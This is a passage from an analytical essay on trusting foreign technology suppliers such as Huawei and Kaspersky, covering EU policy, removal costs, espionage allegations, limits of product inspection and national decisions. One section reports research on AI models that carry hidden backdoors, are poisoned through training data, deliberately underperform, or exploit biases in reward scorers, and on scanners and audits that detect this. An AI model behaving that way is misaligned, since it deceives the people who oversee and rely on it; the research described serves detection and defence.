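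At the end of November, Politico reported that the member states had dropped the plan to name countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, adds that the EU would focus on individual companies instead and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also reports that Huawei could still face restrictions. This is the governments' position, and they must still agree on the final law with the European Parliament, where the Dutch member Bart Groothuis has already criticised the change.

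Dropping the list of countries removes the step that the rest of the Commission's system depended on. If officials have to assess each company separately, they may need evidence about that company, which is what Huawei has been asking for. Or they may ask the same questions about each company's ownership and home government, and reach the same answer without naming China. The outcome will depend on the wording that the Council and Parliament agree on. In either case, China influenced the rules through trade threats rather than access to networks.

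### What removal costs

Estimates of the cost differ widely, partly because the people who made them had different interests.

In 2019 the GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators whose members also include Huawei, estimated that excluding Chinese suppliers would add €55 billion to the cost of 5G in Europe and delay it by 18 months. It attributed about half of the added cost to higher prices, because Ericsson and Nokia would face less competition. An eight-country study that Huawei paid the consultancy Oxford Economics to conduct that year found that restricting a major supplier would raise the cost of building 5G by 8% to 29%.

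Strand Consult's own 2020 estimate of the replacement cost was €3.5 billion for all of Europe, or €7.40 per mobile subscriber. It included equipment that could be upgraded to 5G and would have to be replaced early, but not older equipment that operators would have had to replace anyway. The consultancy describes itself as independent and thinks that operators exaggerate the cost.

| Estimate | Made by | For |
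|---|---|---|
| €55 billion | GSMA, which represents operators and suppliers | Excluding Chinese suppliers from European 5G |
| 8% to 29% more | Oxford Economics, paid by Huawei | Building 5G in eight countries with one major supplier restricted |
| €3.5 billion | Strand Consult, a critic of Huawei | Replacing upgradeable equipment in Europe |
| £500 million | BT, a Huawei customer | Complying with the British rules |
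| Up to £2 billion | British government | Both British decisions of 2020, with a delay of two to three years |
| $4.98 billion | FCC, from operators' applications | Removal by small American operators |
| €3.4 to €4.3 billion, perhaps each year | European Commission | Removal by EU mobile operators |

BT first gave its figure when Britain had only capped Huawei's share, but in July it said the same amount would cover full removal. This is useful evidence because BT would have had good reason to give a higher number. BT spread the cost over five years, during which it expected to invest about £24 billion in total.

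The Commission's estimate is harder to interpret. Its proposal describes €3.4 to €4.3 billion as an annual cost over five years, or €17 to €21.5 billion in total. Strand Consult reads the same figure in the Commission's impact assessment as a one-off cost, equal to €6.50 to €8.30 per subscriber. That implies roughly 520 million subscribers, a plausible number for the EU, so the one-off reading seems more likely. Such an error would still matter a great deal to governments setting the deadline. The European Parliament's researchers found that the Commission had made a strong case for reform but left several gaps in its analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*.

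Most of the disagreement is about timing. Operators replace radio equipment every several years anyway. Two of Denmark's three mobile networks ran on Huawei for 4G and switched when they moved to 5G, and Strand Consult has found no Danish, Norwegian, Belgian or Dutch operator that reported extra costs or delays from such a change. But these operators chose when to switch. Vodafone told investors in 2020 that removing Huawei from its European core networks would cost about €200 million, but that speeding up the replacement of modern radio equipment would be much harder to justify. An operator that bought Huawei's 5G equipment in 2022, against the toolbox's advice, would lose more by removing it early. Whether its shareholders or taxpayers should pay is a political question, and the American experience suggests that removal stalls until that question is settled.

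### Huawei's reply

Huawei has always denied spying for China and says it would refuse an order to do so. In response to the EU proposal, it said that excluding suppliers by "country of origin, rather than factual evidence and technical standards" breaks world trade rules and the EU's own principles of fairness and proportionality, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *EU Plans Phase Out of High Risk Telecom Suppliers*. The Chinese government raised the trade issue at the World Trade Organization in June 2026. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), from another Chinese state newspaper, summarises its complaint that the measures are discriminatory and a disguised restriction on trade. Trade rules make exceptions for essential security interests, so the strength of the complaint would depend largely on whether security is the real reason for the measures.

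Governments may also have excluded Huawei to protect industry or to please an ally. Europe's exclusions benefit Ericsson and Nokia, which compete with Huawei. But Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, lobbied the Swedish government against its ban in 2020 because he feared losing business in China. Australia had no large maker of mobile networks to protect, and China was its biggest trading partner. The United States had no such company either, although it clearly wanted to slow China's progress in technology generally.

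Alliance politics explains more. The United States openly pressured its ally Britain, and President Trump undermined his own government's security case in May 2019 when he suggested that Huawei might form part of a trade deal. A government that believes a supplier endangers its networks should not be willing to accept that danger in exchange for trade concessions. But the risk could be real even if Washington's motives were bad. The Australian agency ran its exercise before most of the American campaign, and lobbying does not affect whether its argument is sound.

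### Allegations of misuse

Huawei's demand for evidence is harder to dismiss because the public evidence is weak. The most specific allegation came from Bloomberg in December 2021. It reported that in 2012 Australian intelligence officers told their American counterparts about a Huawei software update that had carried malicious code into an Australian operator's network. The code recorded traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. Former officials told Bloomberg that Chinese intelligence had worked through technicians who maintained the equipment for Huawei.

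If the attack reported by Bloomberg happened, it is the clearest known case of a government using a domestic supplier's software updates for its own purposes, though it could have happened without the knowledge of Huawei's management. Huawei and the Chinese government denied it, and the Australian operators Optus and TPG said they knew of no such attack. Several of Bloomberg's sources spoke on the record about parts of the story, but nobody has published the code or named the operator, and Australia did not cite the incident when it excluded Huawei in 2018.

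The other well-known case is the African Union headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported, citing anonymous officials, that computers in the building had sent their contents to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m., from 2012 until technicians noticed in January 2017. The organisation then replaced its servers, and a search of the building found hidden microphones.

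China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd, and Moussa Faki Mahamat, chair of the African Union Commission, said it was false. Le Monde did not accuse Huawei, but an Australian researcher later pointed out that the company had supplied much of the building's computing equipment. Huawei replied that the African Union's own staff ran the systems and that it had no access to the data. In 2019 the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with the company.

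Even if the nightly transfers took place, they don't show who arranged them. A Chinese builder, an engineer on contract or an outside hacker could have set them up without Huawei's help. In 2020 Japanese security researchers warned the African Union of another theft from the same building. According to Reuters, a group of suspected Chinese hackers had got into the organization's servers and was copying footage from the security cameras.

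## Whether inspecting a product can establish that it is safe

Huawei and Kaspersky both responded to their critics by letting outsiders inspect their products. An inspection can establish a fair amount about a product, as Britain found when it examined Huawei's equipment for a decade. Schneier (2019) argued in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* that buyers must trust their suppliers completely yet can never verify that the suppliers deserve it, and he is right that complete certainty is impossible.

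### Thompson's compiler attack

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run but people can understand only with great effort. A vendor that opens its product to inspection usually shows its source code.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide a back door where nobody reading source code could find it. Ken Thompson had helped to create the Unix operating system, and his target was "login", the Unix program that checks passwords. The attack takes four steps:

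1. Alter the compiler's source code so that whenever the compiler translates "login", it adds an instruction to accept a second password that only the attacker knows. The source code of "login" stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the alteration.
2. Add another alteration, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it adds both alterations to the result.
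3. Translate the altered source code once, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both alterations from the source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But the compiler must itself be translated, and the installed compiler puts the alterations back whenever it translates either program. "Login" still accepts the secret password, and the source code contains no trace of it. Thompson added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, and that an attack at a lower level, such as in the instructions built into a processor, would be even harder to detect.

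*The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (Lysne, 2018) describes a simpler attack of this kind from 2015. Someone added malware to Xcode, the tool developers use to build iPhone apps, and put the altered copy on a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers who downloaded it unknowingly built infected apps and distributed them through Apple's App Store.

In a 2009 doctoral thesis, David A. Wheeler showed how to partly defend against this by testing a suspect compiler with a second compiler from an unrelated source. The tester uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler's machine code came from that source code, the final output should match the machine code exactly. The test works only if translating the same source code always gives the same output, and if the second compiler doesn't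 contain the same back door. The test also doesn't check whether the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

### Lysne's case against verification

Olav Lysne, a Norwegian computer scientist, asked whether a buyer can verify equipment from a maker it distrusts. A vendor could carry out Thompson's attack more easily than an outsider because it chooses its own compilers. Most experts had considered the attack too far-fetched to worry about, since an outsider would have to tamper with a compiler years in advance. A vendor could put a back door in the compiler and then give suspicious customers the product's source code, which would show no trace of it. Very few employees would need to know, and the product's programmers might not be among them.

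A product's chips can also hide malicious circuits. Lysne cites researchers who showed that 1,341 extra logic gates, on a chip that may have tens of millions, can give an attacker control of a whole system. Their circuit waits for a network message with a particular checksum, then installs the message's contents as new software on the processor. An inspector who read every line of the product's software would not see the circuit. The software tools that turn a chip's design into a layout, or the factory that makes the chip, could add such a circuit without the designers' knowledge.

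Inspectors can also run the equipment in a laboratory and watch what it does, but they can miss a hidden function that activates only on a trigger nobody thinks to test, or that stays inactive when it detects a laboratory. The most efficient way to find ordinary malware is to scan for known pieces of code that a healthy system would not contain. If the vendor added the malware during development, there is no healthy version to show which code doesn't belong.

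Even if inspectors could establish that a product was safe, the vendor could change it with an update the following week. Lysne concluded that verifying equipment from a distrusted maker was not feasible with the methods of the time, and considered it more promising to design networks that limit the damage any one component can do.

### What the impossibility proof leaves open

Part of Lysne's case is a mathematical proof, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s and to Fred Cohen's 1985 thesis on computer viruses. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, P, which can examine any program and always answers correctly whether the program will do some harmful thing, B. A programmer could then write this program, Q:

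*If P judges Q harmful, stop. Otherwise, do B.*

Suppose a checker could correctly judge whether any program is harmful. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker judges the program harmful, it stops without doing any harm. If the checker judges it harmless, it does something harmful. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can judge every program correctly.

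This rules out a single method that is always right about every program, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. Anyone who can read code can establish that a ten-line program that adds a column of numbers contains no back door, and Lysne stresses that the proof does not identify the programs on which a checker would fail. Some versions of the problem can be solved if the program is limited to a real computer's finite memory, though finding the answer for a product of realistic size might take a thousand years.

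The proof also assumes that the checker never passes a harmful program or rejects a harmless one. A buyer who accepts false alarms could use a checker that rejects any program it can't fully analyse. It would reject many harmless products but would not pass a harmful one. The buyer could then require vendors to make their products simple enough to pass, which Lysne thinks most buyers would be happy to do.

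A vendor could supply a mathematical proof that its program stays within agreed limits, and the buyer's computer could check the proof quickly. Researchers in Australia completed a proof of this general kind in 2009 for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, and others later extended it to the machine code. A base station runs far more code than that. A proof also covers only the properties written into the specification, and it normally assumes that the chip works as designed.

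In practice, what an inspection can establish depends mostly on how large and well organized the product is, and on how much the vendor helps. Huawei's equipment was very large and very poorly organized.

### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after it won work on an upgrade of BT's network in 2004. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned, ran and fully funded the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*.

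Several safeguards were meant to keep Huawei from controlling the results. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. From 2014 a GCHQ official chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. Each year the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. They never found a major problem, but they did not judge the technical work. GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), assessed that separately.

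Huawei, while under suspicion, paid the people who inspected its products. The arrangement gave the inspectors source code, equipment and access to Huawei's engineers, and they still published some of the harshest criticism that any telecoms supplier has received. Their difficulties came from what they had to inspect.

The centre tested products individually and as part of operators' networks. The NCSC wanted it to look at every relevant product at least once every two years. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations and three network evaluations, and it had 38 staff at the end of the year.

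#### Matching the source code to the software in use

Inspecting Huawei's source code was useful only if the software running in British networks had been built from that code. To check this, the inspectors needed to compile the code themselves and get the same machine code that Huawei had shipped, apart from differences they could explain.

They first tried in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the source code for the features British operators had bought, and sending that to Banbury. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply everything, and seems to have done so since 2017. Until then, the inspectors had worked from incomplete source code for about six years. The Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, and Huawei could have sent only the relevant code for convenience, but nobody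 could tell from those inspections what the missing code did.

Inspectors who had the full code found that Huawei could not reliably produce the same machine code twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes build computers full of leftovers from earlier work, outdated compilers that could give different results from the same source code, and components that differed significantly despite having the same version number.

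The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* describes how engineers from both sides worked on four products and made the build repeatable for one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version at the time, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each had taken special effort by Huawei. The NCSC wanted matching to result routinely from the way Huawei made software, and doubted that the company would keep it up otherwise.

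Operators also ran different versions of the same product. In 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software for four operators. Huawei said they all came from a single worldwide product line, but the inspectors saw no evidence of this, so they could not rely on findings from other countries.

#### The Board's findings

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board concluded in 2015 that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. The Board reached the same conclusion in its *2016 Annual Report* and its 2017 report, although by 2017 it knew that Huawei had sent partial source code and could not repeat its builds. In 2018 the Board offered only "limited assurance".

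| Report | Conclusion | Source code matched to shipped software |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2016 and 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | None |
| 2018 | Limited assurance | One product of four attempted |
| 2019 | Limited assurance; no material progress | Checks on the other three unfinished |
| 2020 | Limited assurance; limited progress | Eight builds |
| 2021 | Specific faults mostly fixed, but no overall improvement in quality | Eight builds, with a promise to cover all official versions |

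The inspectors became less able to vouch for Huawei's products in 2018 as they learned more about how the company made them. This did not mean that the products had become worse.

The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone. One version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. A later version cut this to six complete copies but still had code vulnerable to 10 publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, but in places someone had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

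In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment that attackers could reach from a customer's connection. Huawei fixed them on time, but its fix added a command that switched off other protective checks.

The following year went better, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported and had made good progress in replacing an obsolete operating system. But a contractual dispute had limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine, and the Board insisted that this not happen again.

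#### Poor engineering or state interference

The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. This seems right for most of them, since they were basic, widespread and embarrassing to Huawei. But the conclusion covers only the defects that the inspectors found, and it is a judgement about motive, which can't be settled by reading the code. A spy who wanted a back door would try to make it look like an ordinary mistake, and it would be easier to hide in a product that already had hundreds of them.

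A government that knew about the mistakes in a product might not need a back door. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, because Huawei had to write the fixes. In 2019 it withheld the full details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei until British operators had protected themselves. China's 48-hour reporting rule, in force since September 2021, could give the Chinese government such findings before operators have installed a fix.

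The NCSC argued that finding so many defects showed the inspection system was working. It had a point, because operators could take precautions against known flaws, and analysing Chinese law would not have revealed them. But the findings applied only to equipment already studied by the inspectors, who could not assume that new products would be similar. American sanctions then forced Huawei to change its components, which led Britain to order the removal of Huawei equipment from its 5G networks.

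### Kaspersky's transparency programme

Kaspersky's programme, announced in 2017, is open to more people than the British centre was but gives them much less time with the product. The company runs 13 transparency centres, in cities including Zurich, Singapore, São Paulo and Kigali. Visitors can examine source code, software updates and detection rules, but not change them. Kaspersky says they can also compile the source code and compare the result with the public version of the product. The inspectors in Banbury struggled for years to do this with Huawei's products.

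Probably the most valuable part of Kaspersky's transparency programme is that visitors can compile the source code they are shown and compare the result with the product the company ships. If they do this properly, they can rule out that Kaspersky ships a different program from the one it shows, unless the compiler is compromised. But they have checked only one version, and they can read only the detection rules that the company chooses to present.

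Kaspersky also moved some of its data processing out of Russia. Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia* reports that suspicious files from customers in Europe, the United States and Canada go to two data centres in Zurich. Fortune (2018) quoted the company's assurance that an independent organisation would supervise the data and that logs would record all access to it. The logs might expose an employee who copied files at random. They would be less useful against an analyst who opened a suspicious file for a good reason and then passed it to the FSB, because the log entry would look the same as one for legitimate work.

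Outside auditors have examined how Kaspersky develops and releases its detection rules. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky successfully receives SOC 2 certification again* describes a 2022 audit, to an American accounting standard, that found suitable controls against unauthorised changes. The auditor was one of the four largest accounting firms. Kaspersky's *Global, Transparent, Trusted*, about the first such audit in 2019, explains that the contract prevents the company from naming the firm. Neither these controls nor the company's own second review of each rule would stop a harmful rule that its leaders had authorised.

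| Measure | What it could detect | How a later change could undo the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | A visible back door or a careless flaw | A new version adds different code |
| Compiling and comparing | A shipped program that differs from the source code shown | The next version goes out unchecked |
| Reading detection rules | A rule that searches for secret documents | A new rule arrives the next day, perhaps for only a few customers |
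| Swiss processing and access logs | Unusual access to customers' files | An update sends the files somewhere else |
| Outside audits | Weak control over who can change the rules | Managers relax the controls or approve a harmful change |

Updates can change a product after it has been inspected, so a complete review would have to check every update before customers receive it. Kaspersky offered the United States such a review, but the Commerce Department rejected it along with the company's other proposals.

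Kaspersky also pays outside researchers up to $100,000 for reporting flaws in its products. These researchers choose what to examine and can study the products that customers receive, so they may find things that a guided visit would not reveal.

### Hidden behaviour in AI models

An AI model has nothing that quite corresponds to source code. Developers write a program that trains the model, and training produces the weights, often many billions of numbers, that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and look at every number. But a single number means nothing by itself, and researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does by studying its weights. Inspectors therefore have to rely heavily on running the model and checking its answers, but a model can behave well until its input contains a secret trigger.

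*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, published by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues in 2022, contains a result similar to Thompson's. It proves that, if standard cryptography is secure, whoever trains a model can plant a back door that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, examining the weights won't reveal it either. The proof does not show that every back door in today's large language models is this well hidden.

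Planting a back door in an AI model can be easy. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reported training models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a back door at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The back door only made the models produce gibberish when triggered, so the experiment doesn't show whether dangerous behaviour is as easy to plant. But an outsider could publish 250 documents on the web, and a developer might then train a back door into its model without knowing.

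Detection has had some success. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests whether any fragment abruptly changes the model's behaviour. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, it detected 36 of 41 that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger, and found working triggers in five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

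Those are good results, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about a quarter of the time. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A state that wanted to hide a back door could test it against the published scanner first.

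Access made a large difference in an earlier experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it had learned that these systems favour recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data worked out the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

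Most customers are in the fourth team's position because they use hosted models, which run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and never see the weights. The developer can also replace a hosted model without sending the customer anything, so there may be no update to inspect.

The most worrying hidden behaviour in defensive AI might be doing a job badly on purpose. A model could find flaws in a power company's software and fail to report a few of them, much as an antivirus vendor could leave out a detection rule. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners published a test of whether such behaviour can be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain circumstances, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. A little extra training on the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved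 the honest models too, which led to false alarms.

An inspector who finds suspicious behaviour in a model may still not know what caused it. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, ordinarily wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike told it the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Distrust of Chinese technology is good for CrowdStrike's business, but the company did not allege sabotage. It suggested that the insecure code was an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The British inspectors had also distinguished bad engineering from interference, but they had source code to examine.

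### Using AI to inspect ordinary software

AI has made accidental flaws in ordinary software much easier to find. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a contest that ended in August 2025, in which seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Microsoft's update for November 2026 contained more than 1,000 fixes, which suggests that such tools have improved a lot since the contest.

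Deliberate back doors are harder to find, especially without source code. In February 2026 the software company Quesma published a test in which it added back doors to open-source programs and compiled them into machine code. It gave AI models the machine code and the tools specialists use to analyze it, but not the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the back doors, and most models also raised many false alarms about clean programs. Current models are considerably more capable, so a new test would probably give better results.

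AI tools may help most by making inspection faster. The Banbury centre had about 40 people and could look at a product once every two years, and in that time Huawei might change much of the code. AI tools could compare each update with the previous version and examine every difference before an operator installed it. They could also help vendors write the kind of mathematical proof that seL4 has, which used to take specialists years. But they would not reveal an extra circuit in a chip, and a vendor could run the same tools on its own back door and keep altering it until the tools no longer detected it.

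A government would also have to trust the AI that inspected the product. If it used an American model to examine Chinese equipment, the model might not report a flaw that American intelligence wanted to use. The government could reduce this risk by having a Chinese model examine the same code and comparing the results, much as Wheeler used one compiler to test another, because the two countries are unlikely to want to hide the same flaw.

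## Which governments accept foreign technology and which refuse it

Governments with much the same public evidence about Huawei have made opposite decisions. By October 2021 Britain had banned the company from its 5G networks, while Kenya's largest operator had launched 5G with Huawei as a main supplier. The equipment was similar, so the decisions probably differed because of the countries themselves. Researchers have tested several possible explanations, including alliances, trade and political systems.

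### Alliance with the United States

In *The US Way or Huawei?*, Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) compared the policies of 70 states, roughly the largest third of the world's economies, as of 15 October 2021. They relied mainly on news reports to score each state from 1 (used Huawei without apparent restrictions) to 4 (full ban). A score of 3 could mean serious legal barriers, a 5G security agreement with the United States, or simply that a major operator had chosen another supplier. Eighteen states scored 1, 23 scored 2 and 23 scored 3. Only Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden scored 4.

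They then used ordered logit regression, which suits ranked outcomes with no fixed distance between ranks. It estimates how much a factor, such as hosting American troops, changes a state's chances of being in each category.

| Tie to the United States | Chance of full use, without and with the tie | Chance of a full ban, without and with the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance or strategic partnership | 41% and 20% | 2% and 6% |
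| American troops (fewest and most) | 44% and 5% | 2% and 25% |
| Share of arms imports from the US (none and highest) | 31% and 8% | 4% and 18% |

These are large differences, though the last two rows compare extreme cases. Part of the effect also comes from the scoring, because a state could earn a 3 by signing an agreement Washington had asked it to sign. Bulgaria signed one in October 2020 and scored 3. In March 2026, Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) still listed Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary and Switzerland as the four of 30 European countries without national rules on high-risk suppliers. Poland scored 4 after signing a similar agreement, but Chinese equipment makes up 38% of its 5G radio network, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2024).

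*Technology War Frontier* (Li, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, counted a country as restrictive if it had explicitly banned Huawei or joined the Clean Network, an American programme whose members undertook to avoid Chinese 5G equipment. About a fifth of the 185 countries studied qualified. Li used linear regression and checked the results with a logistic model. The coefficients imply that a country that received even a small volume of American weapons between 2018 and 2023 was about 15 percentage points more likely to be restrictive than one that received none, other things being equal. Countries that received Chinese weapons were less likely to be restrictive, by about the same margin.

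Li's study is circular in the same way, but more so, because it counted joining an American diplomatic programme as a ban. Weapons delivered in 2022 and 2023 also can't explain policies that countries had adopted by 2021. The study also counted a small country that had never considered the question as accepting Huawei.

American protection seems to make governments more likely to refuse Huawei, but plenty of protected states have resisted the pressure to do so. In Christie and colleagues' scores, Thailand and the Philippines, both American treaty allies, used Huawei freely, as did Kuwait and Qatar, which host large American bases. South Korea, which hosts more than 25,000 American troops, left the choice to its operators.

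### Trade, threat, income and regime type

Two studies appear to disagree about trade with China. Christie and colleagues found that states were more accepting of Huawei if a larger share of their imports came from China. Five other trade measures, including exports to China and all trade with the United States, made no clear difference. Li found that countries that traded more with China were more likely to restrict Huawei, and suggested that dependence on China makes governments protective.

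However, Li's main measure was the trade that a standard formula predicts from the size of a country's economy, its distance from China and its continent, rather than actual trade. A country can score highly just by having a large economy. Christie and colleagues also found that larger economies were more likely to reject Huawei, so the two results may be compatible. Li's suggestion about dependence needs better evidence.

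Neither study offers much evidence on whether fear of China matters. Christie and colleagues used economic size, military spending and distance from Beijing as proxies for the threat a state faces. States with larger economies and military budgets were more likely to reject the company, but distance had no clear effect. None of these measures shows how threatened a government feels, and the researchers thought China's perceived intentions were virtually impossible to measure. India, Vietnam and the Philippines all have territorial disputes with China, but India and Vietnam, which are not American treaty allies, scored 3, while the Philippines scored 1.

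Income is hard to separate from alliance, because many of the richest countries are American allies. Christie and colleagues measured economic size by total output, not income per person, and tested size, American ties and trade in separate models. Their results can't show whether rich countries refuse Huawei because they can afford to or because the United States protects them. Switzerland, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates could all have afforded Ericsson or Nokia equipment, and all scored 1.

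Li found that parliamentary systems were about 18 percentage points more likely to restrict Huawei, and presidential systems about 19 points less likely, than a small comparison group of countries whose parliaments elect a president. Li took this as a sign that democracies see Chinese technology as a threat to their values. But the data group unelected rulers with presidents, so Saudi Arabia's king is counted with Brazil's elected president. Many parliamentary systems are also in Europe, where the United States campaigned hardest against Huawei.

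A country's political system may have more effect on who decides whether to accept foreign technology than on what they decide. In *From Quiet to Noisy Politics*, Calcara (2023) used case studies of Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands to argue that the government takes over controversial decisions of this kind where the executive is strong, as in Britain and France, but leaves more to the industry where coalitions are fragile, as in Italy and the Netherlands, to avoid a split. Calcara did not set out to predict outcomes, and four countries are too few to estimate the effect. Italy is also an awkward example, because in October 2020 its government stopped an operator from signing a 5G deal with Huawei.

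### The equipment already in place

Neither of the large studies measured how much Huawei equipment a country already had, although this seems an obvious factor. Chatham House's *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (2019) pointed out that Australia and the United States could more easily take a hard line because their networks, unlike Britain's, had been largely free of Huawei since 2012.

Figures for Europe allow a rough check. The Elcano Royal Institute's *How much of Chinese 5G technology is still used in Europe* gives the Chinese share of 4G radio equipment at the end of 2019, just before most European governments decided whether to accept Chinese equipment. ECIPE gives the Chinese share of 5G radio equipment several years later.

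| Country | Chinese share of 4G radio, end of 2019 | Chinese share of 5G radio, published 2024 | Score in 2021 (4 = full ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 100% | Not given | 3 |
| Germany | 57% | 59% | 3 |
| Italy | 52% | 51% | 3 |
| Netherlands | 47% | 72% | 3 |
| Spain | 36% | 38% | 3 |
| France | 25% | Not given | 3 |
| Finland | Very little | 41% | 3 |
| Ireland | Very little | Not given | 2 |

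Existing equipment did not decide which governments restricted Chinese suppliers. Belgium's existing networks gave it the most reason to hold back, but it moved to bar high-risk suppliers from its 5G core in June 2020 and chose Nokia for 5G that October. The move from 4G to 5G made switching easier, as it did in Denmark. Finland had very little Chinese equipment in its 4G networks and then bought a good deal of it for 5G.

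A score of 3 is also a poor guide to what equipment is installed on the masts. The Chinese share of the Dutch radio network rose to 72% although the Netherlands had barred Huawei from its 5G core. Rühlig (2025), in *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited*, expects the Chinese share of Germany's radio network to stay at about 60% until at least 2028, and considers the German agreement of July 2024 largely symbolic.

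China and the United States both threatened Germany during its long debate over whether to exclude Huawei from its 5G network. China's ambassador warned in 2019 that exclusion would have consequences, an apparent reference to German carmakers' sales in China. The American ambassador, Richard Grenell, threatened to stop sharing intelligence, but according to Rühlig the threat turned out to be empty. German public opinion was not an obstacle to exclusion. *Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe's 5G Infrastructure* (Rühlig and Turcsányi, 2023) reports that only 30.8% of Germans wanted to cooperate with China on 5G, close to the average of 31.8% across the 11 European countries polled.

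### South Africa and Brazil

South Africa and Brazil both kept Huawei, but Brazil came much closer to excluding it. *Huawei or the US way?* (van der Westhuizen, 2024) compares the decisions they made between 2019 and 2022.

In June 2019, weeks after the United States restricted exports to Huawei, the chief executives of four South African telecoms companies wrote to President Cyril Ramaphosa. They warned that losing Huawei's 5G technology would put more than 100 billion rand of investment at risk. That month, Ramaphosa assured China's president that South Africa would stay with Huawei. He also said publicly that "we want 5G and we know where we can find 5G", and Parliament barely discussed the security question.

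Price and financing made Huawei an easy choice. Its systems were on average 30% to 40% cheaper than those of Ericsson or Nokia, and often came with cheap loans. Rühlig cites a press report that two Chinese state banks had lent $30 billion to Huawei's customers worldwide. Most of Africa's 4G base stations already used the company's equipment. Cobus van Staden, a South African scholar of China, observed that African governments often choose between a Chinese internet and none. This applies more to rural areas in poorer countries than to South Africa, where Ericsson and Nokia also do business, but the United States offered South Africa no money to help it buy from them.

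Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, was close to President Trump and had campaigned against Chinese influence. Trump made intelligence sharing and defence cooperation conditional on Brazil restricting Huawei, and his administration offered some compensation for replacing the company's equipment. Bolsonaro's foreign minister and his son Eduardo both favoured the American side.

Brazil's telecoms companies opposed excluding Huawei because it ran between 40% and 50% of the country's 4G infrastructure. Without Huawei, they would have had two possible suppliers, and they expected prices to rise sharply. The head of one operator, Claro, asked who would pay for the replacement. Farmers also had reason to object, because China bought 34% of Brazil's exports in 2020, compared with 10% for the United States. The agricultural lobby was strong in Congress and the cabinet.

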